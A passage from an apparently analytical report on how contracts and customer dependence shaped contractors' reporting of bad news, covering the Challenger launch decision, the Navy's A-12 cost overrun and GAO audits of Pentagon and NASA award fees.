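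Mason, however, said that Marshall's remarks that evening made little difference to him, and that junior engineers probably reacted to them more than managers did. He and Lund both remembered the final discussion as an unemotional review of the facts that ended in a judgement call. Both men had an obvious reason to remember it that way. But the managers did discuss real evidence, such as the tests on damaged O-rings, so they may have partly persuaded themselves.

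The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) largely agreed with the Commission about the evening before the launch. It found that the first response of Marshall's managers caused Thiokol's management to discount proper technical concerns. But it disagreed about the main cause of the accident, which it attributed to poor technical decisions by senior people at both NASA and Thiokol over several years.

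When Kilminster told Marshall that Thiokol had reversed its position, he also withheld the fact that the company's engineers still opposed the launch. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard about the discussion the next morning and saw the fax. He told the Commission that he would have objected had he known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers were against launching, but he said this after the accident, when most people would have said the same.

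Like Thiokol, Marshall then kept bad news from its superiors. Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the two officials above the project managers in the launch decision, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Mulloy defended this by saying that his level had resolved the issue and no launch rule required him to report it to them. The Commission said it was troubled by Marshall's apparent tendency to contain serious problems instead of passing them on.

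### Rockwell's warning about ice

A second contractor, Rockwell International, had doubts the next morning. It was the prime contractor for the orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle that carried the crew. NASA had left water trickling through the launch pad's pipes overnight to keep them from freezing, and the water had covered much of the tower beside the shuttle with ice. Rockwell's engineers feared the engines might throw or suck pieces of ice against the orbiter's heat-protection tiles.

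Rocco Petrone, the president of Rockwell's shuttle division, followed the problem from California. He testified that he told his managers in Florida that Rockwell could not recommend launching, and told them to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell felt it was not safe.

One of those managers, Robert Glaysher, remembered telling NASA that Rockwell could not give 100 percent assurance that it was safe to fly, then correcting this to say that Rockwell could not give assurance that it was safe. Martin Cioffoletti said he had told Aldrich that the company lacked the data to be sure nothing would hit the orbiter. He thought Aldrich would understand from this that Rockwell did not support the launch.

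Aldrich recalled a weaker warning, in which Glaysher said that the ice added a small risk nobody could quantify and that Rockwell would not give an unqualified go-ahead. NASA's engineers had calculated that the ice would not reach the orbiter, and Aldrich let the countdown continue. Another NASA engineer, Horace Lamberth, told investigators that the warning "just didn't come across" like the ones Rockwell usually gave when it objected to a launch.

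The Commission called Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and noted that the company made no further objection after the meeting. It also criticised NASA, which again seemed to be asking a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. The House committee sided with Rockwell and found that the company's staff had properly conveyed that they could not predict what the ice would do. The committee thought communication had failed partly because NASA had not enforced its requirement for definite statements of readiness. Analysis after the flight showed that some ice travelled far enough to hit the shuttle, although it played no part in the accident.

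Petrone's managers seem to have softened his message, though it may have been firmer than his engineers' views. John Peller, the Rockwell vice president who worked on the problem that morning, told investigators that he thought serious damage was unlikely but could not prove it wouldn't happen. "Cannot assure" fairly summarized his view, but NASA could take the phrase as ordinary caution when Petrone meant it as a no.

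None of the Rockwell witnesses quoted by the Commission mentioned contracts or money. Their case suggests that a customer can weaken a supplier's warning just by asking for proof, even when the supplier isn't known to have been worried about a rival.

### What the contract rewarded

The House committee also criticised Thiokol's contract. According to the Associated Press' *NASA Awarded Thiokol Bonus of $75 Million*, the committee reported that seals had leaked more than 25 times before the accident, yet Thiokol was eligible for a near-maximum incentive fee of about $75 million. The committee said the contract had no penalties for poor performance or for problems in flight.

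GAO's *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988), which drew on the contract files, gives different figures. Thiokol's fee for all its work on the production contract before the accident was $47.8 million, and only $9.3 million of that came from incentives. Thiokol could have earned at most $84.4 million on the whole contract, including ordinary profit. The committee's $75 million therefore looks more like an estimate of nearly the whole fee than of a bonus.

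GAO also found that NASA could cut the fee by $10 million if a shuttle or its crew was lost, provided it could show that Thiokol's design had not met the contract's specifications. The committee was therefore wrong to say that the contract contained no performance penalties, but its claim was true of the problems before the accident, since Thiokol lost no fee for a damaged seal as long as the shuttle came back.

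| Event | Effect on Thiokol's fee |
|---|---|
| Costs lower than the target, for work done before the accident | +$6.9 million |
| First seven pairs of motors fly successfully | +$2.4 million |
| Seals leak but the shuttle returns | None |
| Shuttle or crew lost because the design missed the specifications | −$10 million |

Thiokol thus earned almost three times as much from saving money as from successful flights. NASA's contracting officer later concluded that some of the saving was not real, because Thiokol had overstated its original costs by about $2.2 million. The figures support the House committee's broader complaint that NASA's contract incentives emphasized mainly cost and schedule and did too little to promote safety and quality.

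The incentives that GAO describes don't explain the reversal, though. They paid Thiokol for low costs and successful flights, so Thiokol would probably have lost little or none of its fee by waiting a day for warmer weather. If money influenced the managers that night, it was more likely the money they expected from later contracts. The existing contract offered at most $84.4 million for 23 pairs of motors. At the same rate, the 60 pairs under negotiation could have earned Thiokol up to about $220 million.

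### Did the contract cause the reversal?

The timing makes the contract look important. Thiokol was negotiating its largest order yet for the motors, and NASA had just invited competitors. The managers who reversed the advice not to launch were responsible for the business, while the engineers without that responsibility opposed the launch to the end.

When NASA considered going to court over the accident, one risk it had to take seriously was that Thiokol would claim economic duress, meaning that NASA had used its financial power to extract the recommendation to launch. In discussing this risk, GAO noted that the two sides had been negotiating another production contract at the time. NASA settled, so Thiokol never had to make the claim. The possibility of such a claim isn't evidence that anyone made a threat, and no witness described a threat.

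Thiokol rejected the explanation. Its spokesman, Thomas Russell, said that a competitor would need at least five years to start taking business away, and that Thiokol would have the contract as long as the shuttle kept flying. When asked whether the talks could have pushed the company to act against its best judgement, he said, "I could argue it both ways."

His argument is strong for the contract under negotiation, because in January 1986 NASA could not have bought the motors from anyone else. It is weaker for later orders, because NASA planned for a second supplier to have qualified and built its first eight motors by the time Thiokol delivered the last of the new batch. If that batch ran through 1988, as the Los Angeles Times reported, the second supplier would have been ready in about three years.

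Mulloy took Thiokol's advice to mean that no shuttle could fly with its O-rings below 53°F, which would have ruled out many winter launches just as NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year. A company about to face competition might well hesitate to tell its customer that its product could not be used in the cold. However, no manager admitted to thinking this way, and the testimony the Commission quotes about the private discussion deals with O-rings and Marshall's objections, not the contract talks.

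The timing also suggests that the contract alone does not explain Thiokol's reversal. Thiokol advised against launching at 8:45 p.m. and recommended a launch at 11 p.m. The contract talks and the plan for a second source did not change between those times, but Thiokol learned that its customer strongly disagreed. Its dependence on NASA did not stop it from giving the bad news, but may have made it less willing to insist.

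Another explanation is that Thiokol and Marshall had both grown used to damaged seals. Marshall placed a formal restriction on launches after a bad case of erosion in 1985, and Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. On 9 January 1986, well before anyone knew about the cold, Kilminster signed a certificate that the motors were ready to fly, and it did not mention O-ring problems. The Commission thought that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers had believed the risk was critical. If so, the managers needed no commercial motive to return that evening to what they had believed for years.

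The best-known argument of this kind is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that engineers and managers came to accept O-ring damage step by step while following NASA's rules, and did not knowingly trade safety for business. She allowed that commercial pressure played a part, but by shaping habits at NASA and Thiokol over many years rather than through a calculation made in one night.

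This explains why the managers found it easy to accept the risk, but it doesn't fully explain why they reversed their position. Earlier in the evening they had backed the advice not to launch, and Lund had presented it himself. They dropped it only after Marshall objected, without any new test result. The safest reading is that the customer's objection caused the reversal and the old belief that the seals were good enough made it easier. The evidence that the coming contract influenced the managers is circumstantial. The contract may have made Marshall's displeasure matter more to them, but they might have given way to any important customer. The Commission found only that they gave way to an important customer.

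McDonald's behaviour shows that dependence did not affect everyone at Thiokol equally. He dealt with Marshall's managers in person, and he argued against the launch even after the company had recommended it.

### The opposite worry about a sole source

Some critics suspected that the threat of competition had made Thiokol too eager to please, but GAO's auditors worried about the lack of competition. They wrote in 1986 that the government's only supplier of a critical part "may not have the incentive to identify and correct problems" in quality and safety.

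Marshall's inspectors found 23 breaches of the contract's quality requirements at Thiokol's Utah plant in 1984, and 15 of them had already appeared in at least one of the previous three years. Thiokol's auditors had noticed many of the problems too, but the company had not corrected them effectively. In one case, workers had not marked rejected nozzle parts as scrap, so somebody could have used them in a flight motor.

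These inspections don't show that the lack of a rival was to blame. Marshall's officials told GAO that they had no standard for how many faults to expect, and that other contractors might have had as many. By 1985, NASA had publicly asked other companies whether they could build the motor. Only three of the 1984 faults turned up again that year, but the total rose to 33.

Competition from a rival could give a company more to lose by reporting a fault, as the simple reporting rule predicts, but also more reason to look for faults and fix them. Thiokol's engineers had already found the weakness in the joint, Marshall knew about it, and both organisations were working on it months before the accident. A second supplier might have pushed Thiokol to fix the joint sooner, but would not have made it easier to tell Marshall on 27 January that the motor couldn't fly.

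### What happened to the contract

After the accident, NASA suspended the talks and the plan for a second source. It then had to decide whether to make Thiokol pay. Its lawyers believed they could show that the joint did not meet the specifications, but they expected Thiokol to answer that the specifications were unclear or that NASA had accepted the design. NASA also feared that a long court case would delay the space programme.

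NASA and Thiokol reached an agreement in principle in February 1987 and signed the new contract in May 1988. Thiokol "voluntarily" gave up $10 million, the amount of the penalty for losing a shuttle, and in return NASA agreed not to conclude formally that Thiokol was responsible. Thiokol would also redesign the joint and do other recovery work at an estimated cost of $505 million, which NASA would reimburse without paying a fee. For a time, NASA paid a fee of about 6.2 percent on other work after the accident. At that rate, Thiokol gave up roughly $31 million in profit on the redesign and recovery work.

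Even so, the contract's estimated cost rose from $594 million to $1,367 million, and the most Thiokol could earn rose slightly, from $84.4 million to $86 million after the $10 million deduction.

NASA also replaced the cost incentives with an award fee for the remaining work, so that it could change what it rewarded as problems came up. Half of the award depended on how well and how promptly Thiokol completed milestones such as design reviews and deliveries. The other half depended on broader matters, including quality assurance and cost control. The change gave quality more weight, but a late delivery could now lower the fee.

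GAO's *Follow-up Evaluation of NASA's Solid Rocket Motor Procurement* (1989) found that quality assurance at the plant had improved. In a March 1988 audit, NASA had called the work of Thiokol's quality organisation excellent. The new fee may have helped, but Thiokol and the Air Force, which oversaw the plant for NASA, had also added many inspectors. Worker safety at the plant had improved less, and government inspectors kept finding hazards.

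NASA did return to the idea of competition, but for a new, advanced motor that it expected to start using in fiscal year 1994. It planned to have the contractor build this motor in a government-owned plant, so that another company could take over the work later. GAO warned that owning the plant might not be enough to ensure competition. NASA already owned the plant that made the shuttle's external fuel tank, yet in 1987 it had chosen to buy more tanks from the same company without inviting other bids.

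Thiokol was NASA's only supplier until the new motor was ready. In 1989 NASA planned to buy another 142 motors from the company without competition, for an estimated $2.3 billion. A supplier watching this would have learned that it could still get the next order after a fatal failure, as long as the customer had no other supplier.

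## The Navy's A-12 aircraft: inquiries into late reports of cost and delay

On the Navy's A-12, the contractors and some of the customer's officials kept back news of a large overrun for weeks or months, whereas Thiokol gave its warning about the O-rings and withdrew it the same night. The A-12 was a stealth attack aircraft meant to replace the ageing A-6 on aircraft carriers. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas developed it together, and only people with special clearance could see the programme's papers.

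On 26 April 1990, Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney told Congress that the A-12 programme was on course. Five weeks later, the contractors told the Navy that the aircraft would be late, would cost far more than the contract allowed and would miss some of its specifications. The Navy cancelled the contract in January 1991, before the aircraft had flown.

### A contract with a price ceiling

The Navy awarded the development contract on 13 January 1988, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). It was a fixed-price incentive contract with a target cost of $3.981 billion, a target profit of $398 million and a ceiling price of $4.777 billion. The contractors would bear any costs above the ceiling. They promised a first flight in June 1990 and quoted maximum prices for the first production aircraft.

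Later orders could be worth far more. The Navy planned to buy 858 aircraft, and GAO's *Navy A-12* (1990) gives a projected total cost of $74.3 billion.

The contractors had little experience with the advanced composite materials the design needed. They also allowed themselves only nine months to get from design to assembly, when such work normally took fourteen, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991).

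### How a cost variance forecasts an overrun

Every month, the contractors sent the Navy a report of the cost variance, the difference between the budget for the work they had finished and what that work had cost. Christensen (1999), in *Value Cost Management Report to Evaluate the Contractor's Estimate at Completion*, used the A-12's figures for April 1990 to show how to forecast the final cost from a variance.

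By then, the contractors had finished work budgeted at $1,491 million and had spent $1,950 million on it, a variance of $459 million. Each dollar had therefore bought about 76 cents' worth of planned work. The budget for the whole job was $4,046 million, so if the rest went equally badly,

final cost = 1,950 + (4,046 − 1,491) / 0.7646 ≈ $5,292 million

This is about $515 million above the ceiling, but the official forecast was still $4,400 million. To meet it, the contractors would have had to get $1.04 of planned work out of every remaining dollar. Christensen cites research on completed defence contracts showing that the ratio of work to spending changes little once a contract is 20 percent complete, and usually gets worse. The A-12 was about 37 percent complete and behind schedule. A formula that counts both the delay and the cost variance gives a final cost of $6,612 million.

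### Who knew what before June 1990

The dates below come mainly from the Department of Defense Inspector General.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst notes that the contract could finish about $200 million over the ceiling |
| August 1989 | A design review finds serious technical problems, but the contractors do not report their effect on cost and schedule |
| October 1989 | The Pentagon Comptroller's staff draft a warning of a $500 million overrun and a one-year delay |
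| 27 March 1990 | A Pentagon analyst forecasts an overrun of at least $1 billion |
| 5 April | An internal McDonnell Douglas estimate puts the cost above the ceiling |
| 13 April | Executives of both companies reassure the Pentagon's head of acquisition |
| 26 April | Cheney testifies that the contractors will stay within the ceiling |
| 4 May | The contractors tell the Navy's programme manager that they will very probably exceed it |
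| 31 May | The Navy orders the first six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion |
| 1 June | The contractors formally report the overrun and delay |

The Navy's programme manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, knew of his analyst's estimates in 1989. In reports to his superiors that November and the following February, he replaced them with a lower figure because he believed the contractors' performance would improve. The Comptroller's staff withdrew their warning after the Secretary of the Navy and John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, disagreed with it.

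Cheney was meanwhile reviewing four expensive aircraft programmes, including the A-12. For this review, Gary Christle, who ran the Pentagon office that analysed contract costs, saw the A-12's data for the first time in late March 1990. Within a day or two he forecast the billion-dollar overrun. Christle's superior mentioned the overrun to Cheney at two briefings, putting it at a few hundred million dollars in the first and $1 billion in the second. Betti thought the estimate was out of line with existing figures and did not press it.

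On 13 April, Betti asked the companies themselves. The sources disagree about what General Dynamics told him. The Navy's inquiry, as quoted by the Department of Defense Inspector General, found that the company's chief executive said he still expected to stay within the ceiling. The chief executive later told investigators that he had thought at the time there was some risk of exceeding it by $100 million to $300 million. If that account is right, he withheld a concern from Betti, although he thought the companies could absorb such a loss. But Wayne Abba, who worked for Christle, writes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026) that General Dynamics did mention this possible overrun to Betti.

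McDonnell Douglas told Betti that the cost would stay within the ceiling, but its own estimate from eight days earlier had put the cost above it. This is the best evidence that a contractor gave the customer a more favourable forecast than its own figures supported, though the executive who reassured Betti may not have seen the estimate.

Elberfeld told investigators that the contractors first admitted on 4 May that they would very probably exceed the ceiling. But in a briefing on 10 May, he told his superiors that the contractors had acknowledged on 25 April that they were "at or over ceiling". If the earlier date is right, they admitted it the day before Cheney testified.

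Even after 4 May, the news did not reach Gerald Cann, the Navy's acquisition chief. Rear Admiral John Calvert, who was between Elberfeld and Cann in the chain of command, did not want to take Cann a problem without a solution. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Calvert feared that Cann "may give me a solution I may not like". Elberfeld proposed a candid briefing, but Calvert had him reduce it to a two-page paper. Someone then cut the paper to one page. Calvert told Elberfeld not to bring it to a meeting with Cann about the production order, and Elberfeld did not mention the overrun there.

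The contractors may have waited for the Navy to place the order, since they gave formal notice the next day. But Elberfeld and Calvert had known for more than three weeks that the development contract would probably exceed its ceiling, and they could have told Cann before he went ahead.

### The Beach inquiry on the contractors

In July 1990, the Secretary of the Navy asked Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, to find out why the programme's real condition differed so much from what the Navy had told Cheney's staff. Beach reported in November.

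Beach found that the contractors had seen the growing variances in their own data and should have reported an overrun during Cheney's review. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he traced their optimism partly to pressure from the companies' upper management to bring in cash. The government made monthly progress payments of up to 80 percent of the contractors' costs, and it would reduce those payments if either side forecast a final cost above the ceiling.

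When the government finally applied the reduction in September 1990, it cut payments by about a tenth, from $80 million to about $72 million for every $100 million the contractors spent. Pentagon auditors calculated that the government had already overpaid them by $227 million. The Navy recovered this by cutting later payments, so the overpayment was in effect an interest-free loan, which the auditors estimated had cost the government about $4.2 million in interest. The cash may have been worth more than that to McDonnell Douglas, since the auditors also called its finances weak by industry standards.

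Beach also found that the contractors, with the Navy's approval, had given the impression of passing milestones when they had put off critical work. The Navy accepted one stage of the design review in December 1989 although the contractors had not finished it, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1992).

The Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. Reviews Options After A-12 Ruling* (1995) reported that, after the contractors sued over the cancellation, Judge Robert Hodges rejected the Pentagon's argument that they had misled the Navy by concealing information. In 2001, the court reversed its earlier rulings and found for the government, after Abba testified as the government's expert that the contractors had failed to make progress. In his account, Abba does not say that the court also changed its view about concealment. The two sides settled in 2014.

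Hodges's and Beach's views are easier to reconcile than they seem. The contractors sent the Navy their bad monthly figures, so the programme office could see the variances, but they withheld the conclusion that followed from them. Requiring contractors to hand over every result, as suggested earlier, is therefore not always enough, because the A-12's programme office had the results and still passed on a more optimistic forecast.

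### The Beach inquiry on the Navy

Beach found that the Navy's controls could have revealed the trouble if officials had used them properly. He concluded that Elberfeld had misjudged the cost and schedule, that the head of the Naval Air Systems Command had supervised the contract poorly, and that Calvert had failed to keep Cann fully informed. He also accepted Elberfeld's claim to have often warned his superiors of major challenges. The Secretary of the Navy disciplined all three officers.

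A Los Angeles Times (1990) editorial quoted Beach's warning that similar incidents would recur unless the Navy could solve "this abiding cultural problem". Christensen and Templin (2002), in *EAC Evaluation Methods*, explain that he was referring to all the military services. They write that programme managers "do not always tolerate" an accurate estimate, especially when it could endanger a programme's funding.

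The officials who dealt with the A-12 contractors every week wanted the programme to continue, while Cheney and Congress needed to know whether it should. The economic models leave out this division because they treat the customer as one person who wants to know the truth. A contractor that kept its forecast low could be helping the officials while misleading Cheney and Congress, so it is hard to say how much of the contractors' silence came from fear of the customer and how much from an interest they shared with those officials.

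Even senior officials who wanted to hear bad news had trouble getting it. Abba writes that Betti asked the Navy and the contractors to tell him about any "storm clouds on the horizon", including things that were not yet problems, but still received optimistic forecasts.

The Department of Defense Inspector General nevertheless blamed Betti for accepting general assurances without making the Navy or the contractors show what was wrong with Christle's analysis. Betti resigned in December 1990. Abba thought this criticism was unfair and pointed out that the Navy's investigators had found Betti's actions appropriate. But by Abba's own account, Betti had put Christle and two other members of his staff on the investigating team. Abba also admired the superiors he was writing about, and he wrote most of his article as a student paper soon after these events.

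### Two partners, two different losses

General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas had agreed to split the work, profits and losses roughly equally. Yet for the quarter ending in June 1990, General Dynamics reported a loss of $450 million on the A-12 and McDonnell Douglas reported none. Congress asked the Department of Defense Inspector General to explain the difference.

Both companies followed the same accounting principles but made different assumptions. General Dynamics expected the development contract to finish $800 million over the ceiling and recorded its half, $400 million. It added $26 million for the first production aircraft and cancelled $24 million of profit it had recorded earlier.

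McDonnell Douglas cut about $390 million from an earlier cost estimate for its part of the work, assuming that layoffs and other savings would lower its costs. It offset the remaining loss by assuming that the government would pay claims the contractors had not yet submitted. The company warned investors that the contract could become unprofitable if these assumptions failed. The Inspector General's office called the planned savings vague and unsupported, and concluded that McDonnell Douglas should have reported a potential loss.

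The Navy already knew about the overrun when the companies made these reports to investors. But the two suppliers had the same contract and the same customer, and the losses they admitted differed by $450 million. Dependence on the Navy can't explain that difference by itself. McDonnell Douglas's weaker finances may have made it more reluctant to report a loss, although the review did not establish a motive.

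### Secrecy as a rival explanation

Abba's office normally analysed the data from large contracts and reported its findings to senior managers, often before the armed services had mentioned a problem. The A-12's secrecy prevented this until 26 March 1990, when one of Abba's colleagues gained access. He quickly told Christle that the contract was a disaster. The programme manager had been sending the contractors' reports to the Office of the Secretary of Defense every quarter, but the people there best able to interpret them were not allowed to read them.

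Secrecy weakened other checks too. Aviation Week (1990) reported that the programme omitted a standard report to Navy headquarters because the software that produced it was on a computer in a building without security clearance. In January 1990, Pentagon cost analysts who visited General Dynamics had to hand their notes to the company for a security review. One set went missing, and the company then decided the missing notes had contained nothing secret. The Department of Defense Inspector General questioned a rule that gave a contractor control over the notes of officials checking its work.

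Without this secrecy, Christle might have raised the alarm months earlier. But secrecy does not explain why Elberfeld, Calvert and the contractors, who all had clearance, failed to pass the news on. It also does not explain why Christle's estimate had so little effect after he saw the data and briefed his superiors.

### What silence could gain the contractors

Under the fixed-price contract, the contractors had to pay for the overrun above the ceiling whether they reported it early or late. By staying silent they could gain time, but they could not make a profit on the work already going wrong. As in the early-warning model, the contract did not reward them for admitting trouble early.

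In the spring of 1990, Cheney was deciding which aircraft to cut. Even though he did not take the overrun seriously, he reduced the Navy's purchase from 858 aircraft to 620. If the contractors had admitted the overrun in March, he might have cut the purchase further or cancelled the programme. Their silence is what one would expect from suppliers that depended on later orders. But Beach's explanation was about cash, and neither he nor the Inspector General's office found that the contractors had kept quiet to protect those orders.

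The contractors may also have hoped that the government would eventually share the cost. On 27 June 1990, less than four weeks after their formal notice, the two chief executives asked the Navy to pay everything above the ceiling. In December, the contractors submitted a claim for $1.4 billion. Their hope was reasonable, since Navy Secretary Lawrence Garrett argued for a bailout in January 1991. Cheney refused because nobody could tell him how much more the programme would cost. The government then demanded the return of $1.35 billion in progress payments, but agreed to wait until the courts had ruled.

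### Cost news and safety news

Most of the bad news on the A-12 concerned cost and delay, and the inquiries did not accuse anyone of hiding a danger to aircrew. Officials seem to have been more open about one technical problem, which was that the aircraft was about 8,000 pounds overweight. The Navy told the Department of Defense Inspector General that its staff had fully briefed senior officials on the extra weight and that those officials had reluctantly accepted it. If that is accurate, the programme did not suppress all bad news, although an overweight aircraft was perhaps easier to accept than one the contractors could not afford to finish.

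A report of a serious hazard would probably have met the same resistance as news of the overrun, because fixing the hazard would have added cost and delay, and the report would have gone through the same officers. Outsiders might also have found the hazard harder to detect. Christle found the overrun quickly because the contractors had to measure their costs every month, but there is often no such figure for a hazard.

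### Whether reporting improved afterwards

Beach recommended requiring programme managers to justify their cost estimates and give a best case, a worst case and a best estimate for their main problems. Christensen describes how the Pentagon later required a specific justification for any forecast lower than the one implied by a contract's past spending.

Christensen and Templin tested whether contracts performed differently after the A-12's cancellation. For 240 defence contracts, they compared the cost variance at about 20 percent complete with the variance near the end. If costs always look much worse later, early reports predict the final cost poorly, either because they are too optimistic or because the work deteriorates.

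Among 147 contracts that finished before the end of 1991, the average overrun grew from 1.7 percent to 6.5 percent of the budget for the finished work. Among 52 that started after 1991, it grew from 2.6 percent to 4.4 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. The researchers suggested that the A-12's cancellation had helped change the culture Beach described. However, the two groups' final overruns did not differ significantly, and the newer group included only contracts nearly finished by the time of the study, so it probably left out some long and troubled ones.

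The improvement also did not extend to development contracts, the kind the A-12 had. Their average overrun grew from 2.0 percent to 6.2 percent in the older group and from 0.9 percent to 5.8 percent in the newer one.

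## Audits of award fees at the Pentagon and NASA

The Challenger and A-12 inquiries each examined one programme after it had gone wrong. Auditors of award fees have looked at many contracts, so they can tell how often customers cut contractors' fees. If customers rarely do, the fee gives a contractor little reason to hide bad news.

### What GAO measured in 2005

For its 2005 audit, GAO selected 93 contracts from 597 Defense Department contracts that had award or incentive fees. It took the 12 largest and chose the other 81 at random. The 93 contracts accounted for $51.6 billion, almost a third of what the department had committed through such contracts in five years. The auditors read the contract files and questioned the officials who ran the contracts. For 63 contracts with award fees, they calculated the share of the available fee that the contractor had earned in each evaluation period,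 covering 572 periods in all. They then compared the payments with what they already knew about the programmes' costs and delays.

Auditors estimated that the Pentagon had paid $8 billion in award fees, plus or minus 25 percent, "regardless of outcomes". This total covers both good and bad programmes, and the auditors objected that the payments hardly varied between them. In the median evaluation period, the contractor earned 93 percent of the available fee. Contractors earned 70 percent or less in only 9 percent of periods, and nothing in 1 percent.

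Contractors that lost some of their fee often got a second chance to earn it. About half of the award-fee contracts let officials roll unearned fee over to a later period, and GAO estimated that contractors had at least two chances to earn $669 million. When officials rolled fee over, they moved 86 percent of the unearned amount on average. At that rate, the contractor with the sticking valve could have earned back about $900,000 of the $1.05 million it lost in one half-year.

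Many award-fee plans also paid well for ordinary work. GAO told a Senate subcommittee in 2006 that about half of the contracts in its sample let contractors earn at least 70 percent of the fee for performance that the plan called acceptable, average or satisfactory.

The auditors used four large development programmes to show how far fees and results could diverge.

| Programme | Growth in development cost | Delay | Award fee paid to the main contractor | Share of available fee |
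|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | $3.7 billion (41%) | 33 months | $202.5 million | 85% |
| F/A-22 fighter | $10.2 billion (47%) | 27 months | $848.7 million | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter | $10.1 billion (30%) | 11 months | $494.0 million | 100% |
| Space-Based Infrared System High | $3.7 billion (99.5%) | More than 12 months | $160.4 million | 74% |

The Pentagon cancelled the Comanche in 2004, after its contractor had collected most of the award fee. The infrared satellite system almost doubled in development cost, but its contractor still earned about three-quarters of the fee. The Joint Strike Fighter's 100 percent figure is partly due to accounting. Its contractor had lost fee in some periods, but the programme moved all the lost fee into a reserve that the contractor could still earn.

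These figures don't prove that the officials judged the contractors wrongly. A contractor can do good work on a programme that the government planned badly, and GAO said that weapons programmes often began with unrealistic estimates and immature technology. The fees in the table also partly reflected results, since the programme with the highest percentage cost growth paid the lowest share and the one with the least growth paid the highest. But the fees varied much less than the outcomes did.

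The officials' criteria may explain part of this. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half of the award fee, or $28 million, depended on management, which included how responsive the contractor was to its government customers, how good its contract proposals were and whether its paperwork arrived on time. Officials believed that fees had improved performance on about 77 percent of the contracts. Officials on contracts with award fees cited more attention from the contractor's managers as evidence, even where the programme missed its goals.

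The Defense Department had no data to show that fees worked. Earlier research by GAO, Harvard University and the RAND Corporation had found that incentive fees did not reliably control costs, partly because contractors wanted other things besides profit. GAO summarised that winning future government contracts could motivate a company more than extra profit would. Under the simple reporting rule, future contracts could also outweigh extra profit when a company decides whether to report bad news.

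### Fees tied to results

The auditors wanted other programmes to learn from the few that had found ways to hold contractors accountable for results. The Airborne Laser programme, which was developing an aircraft to shoot down missiles, had paid its contractor 95 percent of the available fee despite a series of overruns and delays. In 2002 the Missile Defense Agency rewrote the plan so that the fee depended on a successful demonstration by December 2004. The contractor missed the date and earned none of the $73.6 million fee.

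This is a stronger incentive than the usual award fee, but it also makes a late warning cost the contractor more. A contractor paid only for a demonstration by a fixed date could lose the entire fee by reporting a hazard in the last month, if the repair ran past the deadline. Under the Airborne Laser plan, the contractor earned no fee for a missed date, whatever the reason, so the plan lacked the payment for early warnings that Levitt and Snyder's model calls for.

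The missile defence programme Terminal High Altitude Area Defense also penalised failure. Its contractor would earn $25 million if one of the first two test flights succeeded, but would owe the government a $15 million credit if the missile missed. A contractor that expected a miss therefore had a reason to say so and ask for more time, as long as the delay cost it less than the failed test.

Another approach, used on an intercontinental missile programme, was a clause that let the government recover fees it had already paid if it later discovered poor performance. This makes it less profitable to hide a fault until the fee board has met. But it also gives a contractor that finds an old mistake a new reason to keep quiet, unless the clause exempts faults that the contractor reports itself.

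### What the Pentagon changed

The Defense Department accepted much of the criticism. In March 2006, according to GAO's record of its recommendations, the department told its programmes to link award fees to events such as design reviews and successful demonstrations. It also said that rollover should be the exception and that contractors should be able to regain only part of the fee they had lost. An April 2007 memorandum required officials to explain in writing why they could not use objective targets instead of an award fee. It still allowed up to half of the fee for satisfactory work, although GAO had wanted award fees reserved for better work. The federal regulation later prohibited rollover.

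A fee for holding a design review on time would give a contractor another reason to put off critical work and still appear to pass the milestone, as the A-12's contractors did.

In its 2017 report on the Defense Department's shift to incentive fees, GAO examined nine recent contracts with award fees and found no rollover and no payment for unsatisfactory work. It also looked at 21 incentive-fee contracts and orders whose costs it could assess. The department expected to meet its cost goals on 15 of them, and estimated costs were about 5 percent below target overall. GAO did not choose the contracts at random, so the results don't describe all such contracts. In the 2005 sample, by comparison, contractors had overrun or were expected to overrun the target price on about half of the incentive-fee contracts.

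The move to formulas probably gives contractors less reason to hide overruns. An award-fee board can penalize only the problems it knows about when it meets, so a contractor may keep its fee for that period by delaying bad news. Under a cost formula, the fee depends on the final bill, so it is the same whether the contractor reports an overrun early or hides it. But the A-12's contractors reported their overrun late even under such a formula. A cost formula also doesn't encourage contractors to report hazards, and a repair adds to the bill, which can reduce the fee.

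It is hard to say whether the reforms improved results overall. The Defense Department began collecting data on larger incentive contracts in 2007 but stopped in 2015, because the work was burdensome and officials did not use the information. After GAO objected, the department developed a new template for recording how such contracts turned out, and updated it in 2022.

### The space shuttle operations contract

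NASA tried a more complex mix of fees after Challenger. In the mid-1990s it was managing 86 shuttle contracts with 56 companies and wanted to save money by combining them. Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, which had worried about ice on Challenger's launch pad, formed United Space Alliance to compete for the combined work. NASA gave the company the Space Flight Operations Contract without a full competition, and they signed it in October 1996. United Space Alliance had been created to serve one customer, and NASA could not easily have replaced it.

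The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Maintenance, Material, and Management Inputs* (2003) describes how the contract paid. This appendix gives the findings of one group of the board's investigators, and the board's main volume takes precedence where the two conflict. The fees could total about $900 million, or roughly 10 percent of the contract's target value. The largest part was an award fee, which could exceed $500 million over the first six years. NASA scored it every half-year:

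| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Management, including cost control | 25% |
| Operational safety | 20% |
| Quality | 20% |
| Use of small businesses | 15% |
| Schedule | 5% |
| Keeping to the planned flights | 5% |
| Supportability | 5% |
| Certain costs | 5% |

Safety thus had its own heavy weight, unlike in the earlier valve example, and counted for more than the three criteria for schedule, planned flights and certain costs combined. But the company could also earn other fees for savings. It could keep 35 cents of every dollar it saved below the target cost, so saving about $290 million would earn it as much as the whole operational-safety share of a $500 million award fee.

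The company could also lose money for delays. It earned more than $207 million in performance fees but forfeited $1 million after a launch slipped by 24 hours in 2000. It lost another $2.9 million when a flight launched more than a week late because, according to NASA, workers had damaged wiring. These sums were small for a company of this size, but Thiokol had faced no contractual penalty for delay on the night before Challenger's launch.

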